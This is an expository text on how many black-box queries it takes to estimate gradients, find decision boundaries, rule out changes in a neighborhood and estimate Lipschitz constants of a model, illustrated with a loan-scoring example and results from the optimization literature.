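Many methods in machine learning avoid going through the features one by one. They shift every feature at once in a random direction u, measure the slope along that direction, and multiply it by u to get a crude estimate of the whole gradient. Averaging over N directions gives

g = (1/N) · Σ [(f(x + h·uⱼ) − f(x)) / h] · uⱼ.

*Gaussian smoothing* draws each entry of u from a standard normal distribution. Smoothing on a sphere draws directions of equal length and multiplies the result by d. A third version, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Bollapragada and colleagues credit to Spall, moves all features at once, each up or down with equal probability, and takes a central difference. One SPSA estimate of the entire gradient takes two queries, regardless of the number of features.

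Suppose the score rises by 0.004 per thousand dollars of income and falls by 0.006 per thousand dollars of debt. Raising both by $1,000 changes the score by −0.002. The method attributes the whole change to each feature, so it estimates both slopes as −0.002. Raising income and lowering debt by $1,000 each changes the score by 0.010, which gives a slope of 0.010 for income and, because debt fell, −0.010 for debt. Averaging the two estimates for each feature gives the correct slopes, 0.004 and −0.006. But each estimate alone is far off, because every feature's slope affects the estimates for the others.

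For a linear function we can calculate the size of this error exactly. With one Gaussian direction, the average squared length of the estimate is d + 2 times that of the gradient, and since the estimate is right on average, its average squared error is d + 1 times. Averaging over N directions divides this by N, so the typical relative error is

√((d + 1)/N).

A prober needs 404 random directions to measure a gradient with 100 features to within 50%, while 101 forward-difference queries would give her the exact gradient. The number of random directions is proportional to d + 1, where d is the number of features. For smoothing on a sphere and SPSA, it is proportional to d − 1, so they need 396. A smaller step doesn't help, because the error doesn't depend on the step size.

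The averaging wastes information in the queries. If the prober took 100 of those Gaussian directions and solved the equations for the slopes, as in interpolation, she would get the linear function's gradient exactly. Berahas and colleagues show that, for the same d directions, the smoothing estimate is the interpolation estimate multiplied by a random matrix that equals the identity only on average. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization*, an earlier paper by Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues (2019), found that perpendicular directions give much smaller errors than Gaussian ones for the same number of queries.

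Berahas and colleagues also asked how many directions are necessary. Their target was a relative error below 50%, which is small enough for a standard optimization method to make reliable progress. To reach a relative error of θ with a failure probability of at most δ, Gaussian smoothing needs more than (1 − 2√δ)(d + 1)/θ² directions, at least when δ is below 1/4 and d, the number of features, is 15 or more. For a 50% error with 100 features and a 5% chance of failure, that is more than 223 directions. They consider this bound weak, and their simulations support this view. In 10,000 runs on a linear function with 32 features, a single direction never brought the relative error below 100%, and 128 directions brought it below 50% only about half the time.

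They then compared the methods on 69 standard test functions, at 5,330 points along the paths gradient descent took. The table gives the share of points at which each method's relative error was below 50%, first with exact outputs and a step of 0.00001, then with output errors of up to 0.0001 and a step of 0.01.

| Method | Queries | Exact outputs | Noisy outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward differences | d + 1 | 95.1% | 41.7% |
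| Central differences | 2d | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Interpolation, random directions | d + 1 | 91.4% | 24.9% |
| Gaussian smoothing, d directions | d + 1 | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Gaussian smoothing, 8d directions | 8d + 1 | 84.0% | 45.6% |
| Sphere, 8d directions, central | 16d | 97.1% | 90.7% |

With noisy outputs, central differences did slightly better than the best smoothing method while using an eighth as many queries. The step of 0.01 is too large for forward differences, which reached 59.0% with a step of 0.001 but were still far behind central differences. This is good evidence for using 2d queries whenever the outputs are inexact. However, these are smooth test functions from the optimization literature, and trained networks with kinks may behave differently.

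### What random directions are still good for

Random directions suit an optimizer that can make fewer than d queries per step. A single noisy estimate of the gradient is inaccurate, but thousands of small steps based on such estimates still tend downhill because the errors average out. In experiments on regression problems, Bollapragada and colleagues found that smoothing did better than differences along randomly chosen single features below a threshold number of directions, and worse above it. The pattern was clearest in problems with many features.

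A prober who wants to understand one decision can't rely on such averaging, but she can use random directions to estimate the function's overall steepness with few queries. The squared slope along a Gaussian direction equals, on average, the squared length of the gradient. For a linear function, the average over N directions has a typical relative error of √(2/N), regardless of the number of features d. Fifty-one queries therefore measure the gradient's length to within about 10%, but they give almost no idea of which features are responsible.

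Random directions also put the prober at little disadvantage when outputs are very noisy. If noise already forces her to make 100,000 queries, the contamination between 100 features shrinks to about 3%. The error from bending can even be smaller with random directions, because averaging over all directions cancels some of it. Bollapragada and colleagues mention earlier work by Hu and Fu that also suggests randomized methods may be efficient when the variance is large. But this depends on the size of the gradient. Lam and colleagues prove that without a limit on that size, the worst-case error of random perturbation is unbounded, because a steep slope for one feature can swamp the estimates for all the others.

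Random directions also give a meaningful answer where the function has a kink. In the one-feature loan model, the score is flat below an income of $30,000 and rises by 0.03 per thousand dollars above it. At exactly $30,000, a forward difference gives 0.03 and a backward one gives 0. Smoothing instead estimates the slope of the average score over nearby incomes. That average has a slope everywhere, and its slope at $30,000 is about 0.015. Smoothing also works near a jump. If the score jumped from 0.40 to 0.70 at $30,000, the slope at $29,000 would be zero, but averaging over incomes with a standard deviation of $2,000 would give 0.053 per thousand dollars. The answer depends on the width of the averaging, which the prober has to choose.

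For a kinked function with Lipschitz constant L, the standard bound on the average squared length of the Gaussian smoothing estimate grows with d²L². Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag (2026), in *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing*, reduce this to the order of dL² by adding exponentially distributed shifts to the Gaussian ones. An optimizer that uses their estimate needs about d times fewer steps, but each step uses more queries, so the bound on total queries stays on the order of d² for a given accuracy.

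### Removing the bias

All the estimates so far are biased because they use a difference over a $2,000 step, which only approximates the slope at a point. Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, show how to remove this bias without an infinitely small step.

For the applicant with the curved score, forward differences with steps of $4,000, $2,000, $1,000 and so on are 0.028, 0.029, 0.0295 and so on, approaching 0.03. The true slope is the first difference plus an infinite series of corrections, 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + …, which add up to 0.002. Instead of computing them all, the prober picks one at random, the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, divides it by its probability, and adds the result to the first difference. In this example, every correction divided by its probability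 is 0.002, so every draw gives exactly 0.03. In general the draws vary, but their average is still the true slope. Each draw takes up to four queries, with one at x, one for the first step and two for the chosen correction.

Ma and Huang also give versions with three, two and one query. The single-query version is unbiased but can have infinite variance, which makes it useless in practice. The others can match the variance of the ordinary two-query estimate. These versions do not reduce the number of queries for a whole gradient, because the method still moves along random directions, and the error from contamination between features remains. The outputs also have to be exact, because the method sometimes picks a tiny step and divides by a tiny probability, and independent noise in the outputs then makes the variance infinite.

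### Finding a minimum is a different problem

Two results from July 2026 settle a long-standing question about minimizing a convex function over a ball when its Lipschitz constant is known and every query returns the function's exact value.

In *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, Kerger (2026) proves that a method without random choices needs at least on the order of d²/log d queries to come within about 1/√d of the minimum. The previous lower bound was of order d. A method that Protasov published in 1996 needs on the order of d²·log²d queries, so the new lower bound and the best known method differ only by logarithmic factors. Kerger credits the solution to an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and checked the proof of the lower bound in the proof language Lean. In the proof, an opponent answers the queries without having fixed the function in advance.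 The function is the maximum of d/2 linear functions, and the opponent chooses each answer to reveal as little as possible about their slopes. If the method makes too few queries, two functions remain that fit every answer but have minima far apart.

Zhang and colleagues, whose result covers randomized methods, also consider coarser targets. Getting within α of the minimum takes about d·min(d, 1/α²) queries, up to a logarithmic factor. The count grows as α shrinks until α reaches about 1/√d, then stays near d².

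An optimizer that sees gradients needs about d of them to reach an accuracy of 1/√d. An optimizer that sees only values can measure each gradient with d + 1 queries, so it can reach the same accuracy with about d² queries. Getting each gradient from far fewer than d values, perhaps by reusing queries from earlier steps, would bring the total below the lower bound, so no such shortcut exists for these functions. Measuring one gradient at one point still takes d + 1 queries, and the d² applies only to searching for the minimum.

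### When the output is only a label

Finite differences can't measure the slope when the bank discloses only a label. Nearly every small step gives an estimated slope of zero, and a step that crosses the threshold gives 1/h, which depends only on the step size h. No number of labels can reveal the slope at the applicant's position, because the score could vary in any way there as long as it stays on the same side of 0.5.

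What labels do reveal efficiently is where the decision changes. Suppose the bank refuses applicants with an income of $20,000 and approves them at $50,000. The prober queries the midpoint, $35,000, and the bank approves, so there is a change somewhere between $20,000 and $35,000. She queries $27,500, the bank refuses, and the interval shrinks to $7,500. Each query of this *bisection* halves the interval, so the number needed is

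log₂(length / accuracy),

rounded up. Finding the threshold to within $1 on a line $30,000 long takes 15 queries, and each further decimal place takes three or four more. In the one-feature model the search ends at $33,333, where the score reaches 0.5.

Bisection needs two starting points with different labels, and finding them can be the hard part. It also finds only one change of label. If the bank approved at $24,000, refused again at $26,000 and approved above $33,333, the same 15 queries would find the change at $33,333 but miss the approved band lower down.

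Labels are more informative at the boundary, where the score is 0.5, because the label after a small step shows whether the score went up or down. The prober can add $1,000 of debt, which turns the approval into a refusal, and then bisect to find how much extra income restores the approval. With slopes of −0.006 for debt and 0.004 for income, she needs $1,500, so a dollar of debt lowers the score as much as $1.50 of income raises it. Repeating this for each remaining feature gives the ratios between all the slopes, provided the steps are small enough for the boundary to be nearly flat. For ten features, at 15 queries per search, the total is about 150.

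The ratios give the direction of the gradient at the boundary but not its length, because a second model whose score was always twice as far from 0.5 would assign the same labels with slopes twice as steep.

The same limit applies to comparisons, where the prober submits two inputs and learns only which has the higher output. People and language models often give judgments in this form. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) shows that if the comparisons are always correct, finding the gradient's direction to within a small error η takes on the order of d·log(1/η) comparisons, and no method can do better. Comparisons can't reveal the gradient's length, for the same reason that labels can't. If the comparisons are sometimes wrong but always more likely right than wrong, repeating each one and taking a majority vote gives nearly the same result.

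The slope of a population's average rating is harder to measure from comparisons. Suppose half the people in one population rate an input z at 3z and the other half rate it at −z, so the average is z, which rises as z increases. In a second population, half rate it at z and half at −3z, so the average is −z, which falls. Each person in the first population ranks any two inputs exactly as their counterpart in the second does, so no number of correct comparisons can show whether the average rises or falls.

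Mistakes can make this question answerable. People tend to be less reliable when two options are close, and in many standard models the chance of a correct answer rises smoothly with the gap between them. A prober can therefore learn about the size of the gap from how often the answers disagree. Chen and colleagues prove that a prober can recover the gradient from such answers, up to one unknown scale factor, even for an average over a population. Estimating this scaled gradient to within η takes on the order of d²/η⁴ comparisons, or d²/η³ if the second derivatives also change at a limited rate. No comparison-based method can improve on either count by more than a constant factor.

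## How many queries does it take to rule out a change anywhere in a neighborhood?

The eleven queries that measure the loan model's slopes cannot rule out a sharp change in one corner of the applicant's neighborhood. To do that, the prober has to spread queries over the whole box.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries over attributions, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* includes a theorem on how many they take. The method is to draw inputs at random from the neighborhood and query each one. Suppose that somewhere in the box the score is at least ε higher than the applicant's, and that the score has Lipschitz constant L, where the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single feature. Then n random queries find a score above hers with probability at least

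1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^d)^n.

The proof uses the area around the peak, the point in the box with the highest score. The score can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from the peak, so at any point less than ε/L away it has fallen by less than ε and is still above the applicant's. These points form a cube around the peak with sides of length 2ε/L. The cube's volume is (2ε/L)^d and the box's is δ^d, so a random query lands in the cube with probability (2ε/(Lδ))^d. All n queries miss it with probability (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^d)^n, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. The same argument works for a fall in the score, with a cube around the lowest point.

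In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. For the loan model, this could mean the prober has rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 across all applicants. If incomes range from $0 to $200,000, the box contains incomes within $5,000 of the applicant's, and similar ranges for the other features. The prober wants to detect a rise of one percentage point in the score.

The cube's sides are 0.02 long, or 40% of the width of the box. With one feature, a random query hits the cube 40% of the time, and five queries are enough to detect the rise with at least 90% probability. With five features, the chance of a hit is 0.4⁵, about 1%, and the prober needs 224 queries for the same 90% probability. Ten features take about 22,000 queries and twenty take about 209 million.

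### What drives the count

When the cube is a small part of the box, the number of queries that keeps the chance of a miss to β is very nearly

n = ln(1/β) · (Lδ/(2ε))^d.

The fraction in brackets is the largest rise that the Lipschitz constant allows in the box, divided by ε, the smallest rise that matters. The applicant is at the center of the box, so no point in it is more than δ/2 away from her, and the score can rise by at most Lδ/2. In the example, that is 0.025, which is 2.5 times the 0.01 that the prober cares about, so each extra feature multiplies the count by 2.5. If the ratio were below 1, the score could not rise by ε anywhere in the box, and the prober would not need to search.

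Halving ε doubles this ratio, which multiplies the count by about 2^d. With ten features, looking for a rise of 0.005 instead of 0.01 takes about 1,024 times as many queries, or 22.5 million. Doubling the width of the box or the Lipschitz constant has the same effect. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the count.

Assuming L = 1 is also quite generous. The one-feature loan model's constant of 0.03 per thousand dollars is 6 in the rescaled units. With L = 6 and ten features, the count is 1.3 trillion queries. The prober also has to know L in advance. This is possible if, for instance, the developer built a limit on L into the network, as in the designs that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews.

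The count also depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change in any feature, L = 1 means that moving all ten features by 0.01 at once changes the score by at most 0.01. If it is straight-line distance instead, the same move could change the score by about 0.03. The points around the peak with a score above the applicant's would then form a ball, which in ten dimensions fills only about 1/400 of the cube around it, so the count would be 8.8 million instead of 22,000.

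The theorem counts any rise as a detection, however small, so it assumes exact outputs. A query near the edge of the cube may return a score only 0.0001 above the applicant's, and if the bank rounds to two decimals, the prober will probably not see the difference. If she wants a query that shows at least half of the rise, it has to land within ε/(2L) of the peak, in a cube half as wide. With ten features, that again takes 22.5 million queries.

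Random noise increases the number of queries further. According to *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations* (2018), the smallest error a method can guarantee after n queries when searching for a function's highest or lowest point shrinks like n^(−α/(2α+d)), where α measures the function's smoothness and d is the number of features. For Lipschitz functions, α is 1, so the number of queries needed to reach error ε grows like 1/ε^(d+2). With ten features, halving ε then takes 4,096 times as many queries instead of 1,024. The extra factor of four is the usual increase needed to average out noise when the error is halved.

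### Peaks near the edge of the box

The formula can greatly underestimate the number of queries needed if the peak is near the edge of the box, because part of the cube around it then lies outside, where the prober makes no queries. The proof assumes that the whole cube fits inside the box, even in the updated version that Bilodeau and colleagues published in PNAS in 2024. If the peak is at a corner, only half of the cube's width is inside the box in each feature, so only 1/2^d of its volume is inside. For ten features, a random query then hits the cube with probability 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, and the prober needs 22.5 million queries for a 90% chance of detection.

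This matters more as the number of features grows, because most of a high-dimensional box's volume is close to an edge. In the example, the whole cube fits only if the peak is at least 0.01 from the edge in every feature. That is true of 60% of positions with one feature, but only 0.6% with ten. Most peaks still lose much less of the cube than a corner peak does. With ten features, about 35% of the cube stays inside the box, averaged over all positions.

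A peak in a corner can also be easy to find. If the score rises steadily across the box, it is highest at a corner. But about half of the box scores higher than the applicant, and a few random queries will show this. The peak is hard to find when it is a narrow spike in the corner of an otherwise flat score.

A regular grid avoids the problem. The prober divides each feature's range into three equal parts and queries every combination of their midpoints. Every point in the box is then within 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, of a grid point in each feature. The score at the grid point nearest the peak is at most 0.0083 below the peak, so a rise of 0.01 shows up there as a rise of at least 0.0017. With ten features, the grid has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points.

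The table compares the two methods in this example. The figures for random queries are for a 90% chance of detecting the rise, while the grid is certain to detect it.

| Features | Random, whole cube in the box | Random, peak at a corner | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,195 | 243 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 22.5 million | 59,049 |
| 20 | 209 million | 220 trillion | 3.5 billion |

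The prober can also query the grid points in random order and stop early. At least one grid point reveals the peak, wherever it is, so after querying 90% of the grid she has a 90% chance of having found that point. For ten features, this takes about 53,000 queries, which is more than the theorem's figure but far fewer than random queries take to find a peak in a corner.

### Why no method avoids the exponential growth

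A cleverer method could save some queries, but the number needed would still grow exponentially with the number of features, because the model's output could change in any small region the prober has not queried.

Suppose the score is the same throughout the box except in one small cell, where it rises by ε at the center and falls back to its usual value at the sides. With Lipschitz constant L, this bump fits in a cell with sides of length 2ε/L. In the example that length is 0.02, so two cells fit along each feature, one at each end of the range, with the applicant in the gap between them. With ten features, the bump could be in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate cells.

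A query outside the bump's cell returns what it would if the score were flat, so the prober learns only that the bump isn't in the cell queried. If the bump is equally likely to be in any cell, n queries find it with a probability of at most n/1,024. A method that finds the bump with 90% probability, whichever cell it is in, and never reports one when the score is flat therefore needs about 920 queries. With a 5% false alarm rate allowed, it would still need about 870.

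Choosing each query based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because the outputs are all the same until a query hits the bump. Choosing queries at random doesn't help either, because the limit of n/1,024 applies to every list of queries the method might choose. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the lower bound holds even if every query returns the gradient along with the score. The gradient is zero everywhere outside the bump, as it would be for a flat score, so white-box access to gradients doesn't help in this worst case.

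The figure of 920 is low because only two whole cells fit along each feature, although the box is 2.5 cells wide. Letting the bump be centered anywhere gives a better bound. Each query reveals only bumps centered less than 0.01 away, and these centers fill at most 0.4¹⁰ of the box, so finding the bump with 90% probability takes at least about 8,600 queries. The randomly ordered grid takes about 53,000, so the number of queries needed for ten features is between these two figures.

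To be certain, a method must cover the whole box with the small cubes around its queries, which takes at least (Lδ/(2ε))^d queries, or 9,537 here. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives the same formula for finding a minimum to within ε. His proof uses a "resisting oracle" that answers 0 to every query and places the dip only after the method has stopped. He concludes that a uniform grid is optimal in the worst case. Fawzi (2019), in *Topics in Convex Optimisation*, proves slightly looser bounds by the same reasoning. On a box of side 1, a grid needs at most (⌊L/(2ε)⌋ + 2)^d queries, and any method needs at least ⌊L/(3ε)⌋^d − 1 queries on some function, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

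The worst case is a flat score with one narrow bump, but many models are easier to search. Suppose a query returns a score 0.02 below the applicant's. To reach a score 0.01 above hers, the score would have to rise by 0.03, which with L = 1 requires moving at least 0.03 away. The query therefore rules out such a score at any closer point, while a query that returned the applicant's own score would rule it out only within 0.01. A broad hill also makes the search easier, because slightly higher scores show where to query next. *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations* notes that choosing queries adaptively often reduces the error considerably in practice, even though it cannot improve the worst-case rate.

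Someone who can read a network's weights can analyze its formula instead of searching point by point. This avoids the limit on queries but doesn't make the problem easy. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that complete verification of networks with ReLU units, which always determines whether a property holds throughout a region, is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

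### As hard as copying the model

The bump argument implies that, in the worst case, finding the highest score in the box takes roughly as many queries as learning the score at every point, even though the first task seems much easier.

Krieg (2018), in *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional Cʳ-functions*, states this as a pair of inequalities. Let n_max(ε) be the number of queries needed to find a function's maximum to within ε, and n_copy(ε) the number needed to build an approximation that is within ε of the function everywhere. Then

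n_copy(2ε) ≤ n_max(ε) ≤ n_copy(ε).

The second inequality holds because a good approximation has nearly the same maximum as the function. For the first, suppose there are too few queries to approximate the function to within 2ε. Then some allowed function is zero at every queried point but has absolute value above 2ε somewhere else. If it is negative there, its negation has a peak above 2ε. The prober cannot tell the function with this peak from one that is zero everywhere, so the maximum could be 0 or more than 2ε, and any estimate is off by more than ε for at least one of the two functions.

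This argument needs the class of allowed functions to be symmetric, so that it contains the negative of each function, and convex, so that it contains all averages of its members. Functions with a given Lipschitz constant meet both conditions. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) shows that finding the maximum is just as hard for one class that isn't convex. *Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces* (2016) states the same relation in terms of error. With the same number of queries, the guaranteed error for the maximum is at least half the error for the copy and at most equal to it.

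So enough queries to rule out every small rise or fall in a neighborhood, whichever model is being probed, are also enough to build an approximate copy of the model there.

### What smoothness saves

A Lipschitz constant alone allows sharp spikes in the score. If the slope must also change gradually, a bump of the same height has to be wider, so fewer bumps fit in the box and fewer queries are enough to find one.

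Suppose the function has r derivatives and there is a limit on their size. Making a bump half as wide then makes it at most about 1/2^r as high. With r = 1, the bump loses half its height, and with r = 2 it loses three quarters. A bump of height ε must therefore be at least about ε^(1/r) wide, and the number that fit in a box with d features is of the order of

ε^(−d/r).

Krieg confirms this rate for approximating the whole function. With ten features, halving ε multiplies the number of queries needed by 1,024 when r = 1, by 32 when r = 2 and by 4 when r = 5.

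When the score varies smoothly, the prober can make use of this by estimating slopes as well as scores. In Krieg's method, the prober places a small cluster of queries at each point of a regular grid, estimates the derivatives there by finite differences, and uses those estimates to predict the score in the surrounding cell.

If the score is smooth enough, a single cluster of queries can cover the whole neighborhood. As before, a prediction from the slopes at one point is off by at most Mρ²/2, where M limits the bending and ρ is now the largest change in any feature. The box extends 0.025 from the applicant in each feature, so with M = 16, her eleven queries are enough to predict every score in the box to within 0.005, or half a percentage point. If her slopes are zero, no score in the box can be 0.01 higher than hers.

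With M = 100, each cluster gives the same accuracy only within a distance of 0.01. The prober then needs three clusters per feature, or 59,049 clusters of eleven queries each, which is eleven times as many queries as the plain grid needs. Smoothness starts to save queries at finer resolutions. For a rise of 0.0001, the plain grid needs about 10²⁴ queries and the clusters need about 10¹⁵, both far more than any audit could make.

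The rate ε^(−d/r) also leaves out a factor that depends on the number of features, d. Krieg studied functions on a box of side 1 whose derivatives up to order r are at most 1 in size. For r = 1, the number of queries at a fixed ε grows like d^d, apart from factors of the form c^d. It grows this fast because the score can have a slope of 1 in each feature, so it can change by d when all the features change by 1. For even r, the number grows more slowly, like d^(d/2), but still faster than exponentially.

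The number of queries can still grow exponentially with the number of features, d, even when the function is infinitely smooth. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) discusses functions whose derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski proved in 2009 that approximating such a function everywhere, with any error below 1, takes at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ queries, which is 32 for ten features and about 10¹⁵ for a hundred.

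The proof works much like the argument that a linear model needs d + 1 queries. It adds the features in pairs to get x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄, and so on. Each of these sums can be included in a product or left out, so there are 2^⌊d/2⌋ possible products. If the prober makes fewer queries than this, some weighted sum of the products is zero at every point she queried but not everywhere. Once rescaled so that its largest value is 1 or −1, this weighted sum satisfies the limits on the derivatives, and her queries can't distinguish it from a function that is always zero. The queries miss it because it combines many features at once, not because it has a narrow spike.

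Krieg and Ullrich also describe a 2017 result by Robert Kunsch that random choices do not remove the exponential growth for this class, even if a query can return any linear measurement of the function, such as a slope or an average over a region. But they caution that smoothness can still help. Jan Vybíral showed in 2014 that under a somewhat different limit, on a weighted sum of the derivatives of each order, the count for a fixed ε grows only as a power of d. Both classes consist of infinitely smooth functions, and a prober would have difficulty telling from outside which limit a model satisfies.

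### Accepting that a small region may go unnoticed

The prober can avoid the exponential growth altogether if she is willing to miss changes that affect only a small part of the neighborhood. Suppose she wants to find any change that affects at least a fraction v of the box. A random query misses the affected part with a probability of at most 1 − v, and n independent queries all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − v)^n, which is less than e^(−vn). To keep the chance of a miss to β, she therefore needs at most

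n = ln(1/β)/v

queries, rounded up. For a change that affects 1% of the box, 231 queries give a 90% chance of finding it, whether the model has ten features or ten million. If the bank would refuse one in a thousand nearby applicants, the prober needs 2,303 queries for a 90% chance of finding a refusal and 4,606 for 99%.

The formula requires neither smoothness nor a Lipschitz constant. It works for decision trees, whose scores change abruptly, and for models that return only a label, as long as the prober can recognize the change when a query lands on it. No other method can do much better without further assumptions. For example, if the box consists of a hundred equal parts and the change could be in any one of them, finding it with 90% probability takes at least 90 queries.

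The queries have to be random because, without a limit on how sharply the score can change, a model could give the expected output at a million fixed test points and a different one everywhere else. So the grid, which was the safest choice for a Lipschitz function, guarantees nothing here.

Choosing queries at random also makes it possible to estimate averages, such as the share of refusals, with few queries. Krieg notes that for functions with r bounded derivatives, a method without random choices needs on the order of (d/ε)^(d/r) queries to guarantee an estimate within ε of the average.

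An approximate copy of the model can also take fewer queries to build if it only has to be accurate on average, though such a copy may be badly wrong in small regions. Krieg and Ullrich give an example in which the limit applies to the average squared size of the derivatives that use each feature at most once. Reaching an average error of ε with random queries then takes on the order of d^q queries, where q = ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 2.3, so ten times as many features take about 200 times as many queries.

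The number of features does not appear in the formula ln(1/β)/v, but it affects v, because a region that covers a fixed share of each feature's range fills less of the box as features are added. A region that covers half the range of each of ten features fills only about 0.1% of the box. With a hundred features, a region can cover 90% of every range and still fill less than 0.003%. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a case of the same formula. The cube around the peak covers 40% of each feature's range, but with ten features it fills about 0.01% of the box, so finding it takes 22,000 queries.

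Whether the prober can ignore such a region depends on how inputs reach the model. If nearby applicants are spread evenly over the box, a region that fills 0.01% of it affects one in ten thousand of them. If they are not spread evenly, she can draw her queries from realistic applications, and v becomes the share of those applications that the change affects. But an applicant looking for a way to get approved does not choose inputs at random, and may use a friend's successful application to find a region that thousands of random queries would miss.

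## Can the irregularity itself be measured with queries?

The number of queries needed to rule out a change grows with L^d, so an error in the Lipschitz constant L can produce a much larger error in the query count. If a prober of the ten-feature loan model assumes half the true constant, she makes about a thousandth of the queries she needs. Unless the developer has built a limit on L into the model, she has to estimate it from the outputs.

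The simplest method is to query many inputs, divide the change in score by the distance for every pair, and keep the largest ratio:

L̂ = max |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| / |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

In the one-feature loan model, the score rises by 0.03 per thousand dollars between $30,000 and $40,000 and is flat elsewhere. Queries at $10,000, $25,000, $35,000 and $50,000 return 0.40, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. The steepest slope between any two of these points is 0.015, from $25,000 to $35,000, which is half the true constant of 0.03. Two more queries at $32,000 and $38,000 are both within the range where the score rises, so the slope between them is 0.03.

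When outputs are exact, L̂ cannot exceed L, because L is the largest ratio over all pairs and the prober has seen only some of them. But L could be far larger. If the score also fell by 0.5 and recovered within a dollar of $36,000, all six queries would still return the same values, but L would be at least 500 per thousand dollars. Keslin (2026) likewise argues in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every possible input.

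A common remedy is to multiply L̂ by a safety factor. *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) traces this to Strongin's 1973 work. A factor of two would have corrected the estimate from the first four queries, but no factor is large enough for every spike.

With noisy outputs, L̂ is not even a lower bound on the true constant. If noise makes the outputs of two queries one dollar apart differ by 0.01, the slope between them is 10 per thousand dollars, over three hundred times the true constant. More queries make this worse because they produce more pairs that are very close together.

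### Extrapolating from the steepest slopes

In 1996, Wood and Zhang proposed a way to estimate how much the largest sampled slope falls short of L. As Huang describes it, the method is for functions of one feature. The prober samples slopes in batches, records the steepest in each, and estimates L from how these maxima are distributed below it. If slopes were spread evenly between 0 and L, for example, the steepest of nine would average 0.9·L, so dividing the average maximum by 0.9 would estimate L.

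Real slopes are not spread evenly, so Wood and Zhang fitted a more flexible curve, the *reverse Weibull distribution*. It gives the probability that a batch's maximum is at most s as

exp(−((a − s)/b)^c), for s below a.

Here b sets the width of the curve, c sets its shape, and a is the largest value the maximum can take. The fitted a is the estimate of L. The curve comes from extreme value theory, according to which maxima of large batches often follow this distribution when the sampled quantity has an upper limit.

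The estimate can be higher than every slope in the sample, which corrects for ordinary bad luck in sampling, but it can't detect a spike that no query has touched. If every sampled slope comes from the gentle rise between $30,000 and $40,000, the fitted limit will be near 0.03, and the curve may fit the data very well even if there is a spike elsewhere.

### How many queries an estimate takes

Random pairs become less useful as the number of features grows. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, consider any function with Lipschitz constant L on a box of side 1, using straight-line distance. They prove that two random inputs show a slope above t·L with probability at most

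5·e^(−c·d·t²),

where c is a fixed positive number. Since n queries give about n²/2 pairs, the number needed to see even half of L grows exponentially with d. A function that simply returns its first feature shows why. Its constant is 1, but with 100 features two random inputs are typically about 4 apart, while their first features differ by at most 1. Most pairs therefore show a slope below 1/4.

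The prober can avoid this problem by placing queries close together. With d + 1 queries she can measure the gradient at a point, and the gradient's length is the steepest slope there. In the example, 101 queries give L exactly. For other smooth functions, she still has to find the point where the gradient is longest.

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, worked out how hard this is. They assume that every second derivative is at most K in size. For straight-line distance and exact outputs, Huang's bound says that any method guaranteed to estimate L to within η on a box of side δ needs at least

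(δK/(20η))^d

queries. The product δK limits how much any one slope can change while one feature crosses the box. If it is 1 and the prober wants L to within 0.01, she needs at least 3,125 queries for five features and 9.8 million for ten.

The reason is similar to the bump argument for finding a change in the score. A ripple that makes the function steeper by η must be about η/K wide, since the slope can't change faster than K allows. Roughly (δK/η)^d such ripples fit in the box, and any one of them could be there. With δ = 0.05, K = 20 and η = 0.01, a ripple might change the score by only about 0.000005, which is too small for any bank to report. Measuring L precisely can therefore take many queries to find features of the model that are too small to matter.

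Huang and colleagues also give a method whose query count grows at the same rate. It divides the box into small cubes, fits a plane to the outputs in each, and keeps the steepest plane. But the prober needs K, the limit on how fast the slopes change, to know how small the cubes must be. K is unknown, just as the limit on the slopes was, and estimating it from queries would require a limit on the third derivatives.

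With Gaussian noise, the number of queries grows as (1/η)^(d + 4) instead of (1/η)^d, apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten features, halving the error then takes about 16,000 times as many queries, instead of 1,024 times as many. Huang proves this for inputs drawn at random and notes that the number of queries grows at the same rate for estimating every slope throughout the box, so finding only the steepest slope is no easier.

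A related result covers random queries without noise. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, prove that for a twice-differentiable function, n random queries include a pair with a slope close to L, except with probability at most

3·exp(−nκτ^(2d−1)).

Here τ sets how close the slope must be to L, and κ is a constant that depends on d. The exponent comes from the conditions a good pair of queries must meet. Each query must lie within about τ of the steepest point, which has a probability proportional to τ^d. The two must also be on opposite sides of that point and nearly in line with its gradient, which contributes another factor of τ^(d−1). With ten features, halving τ multiplies the number of queries in this guarantee by 524,288.

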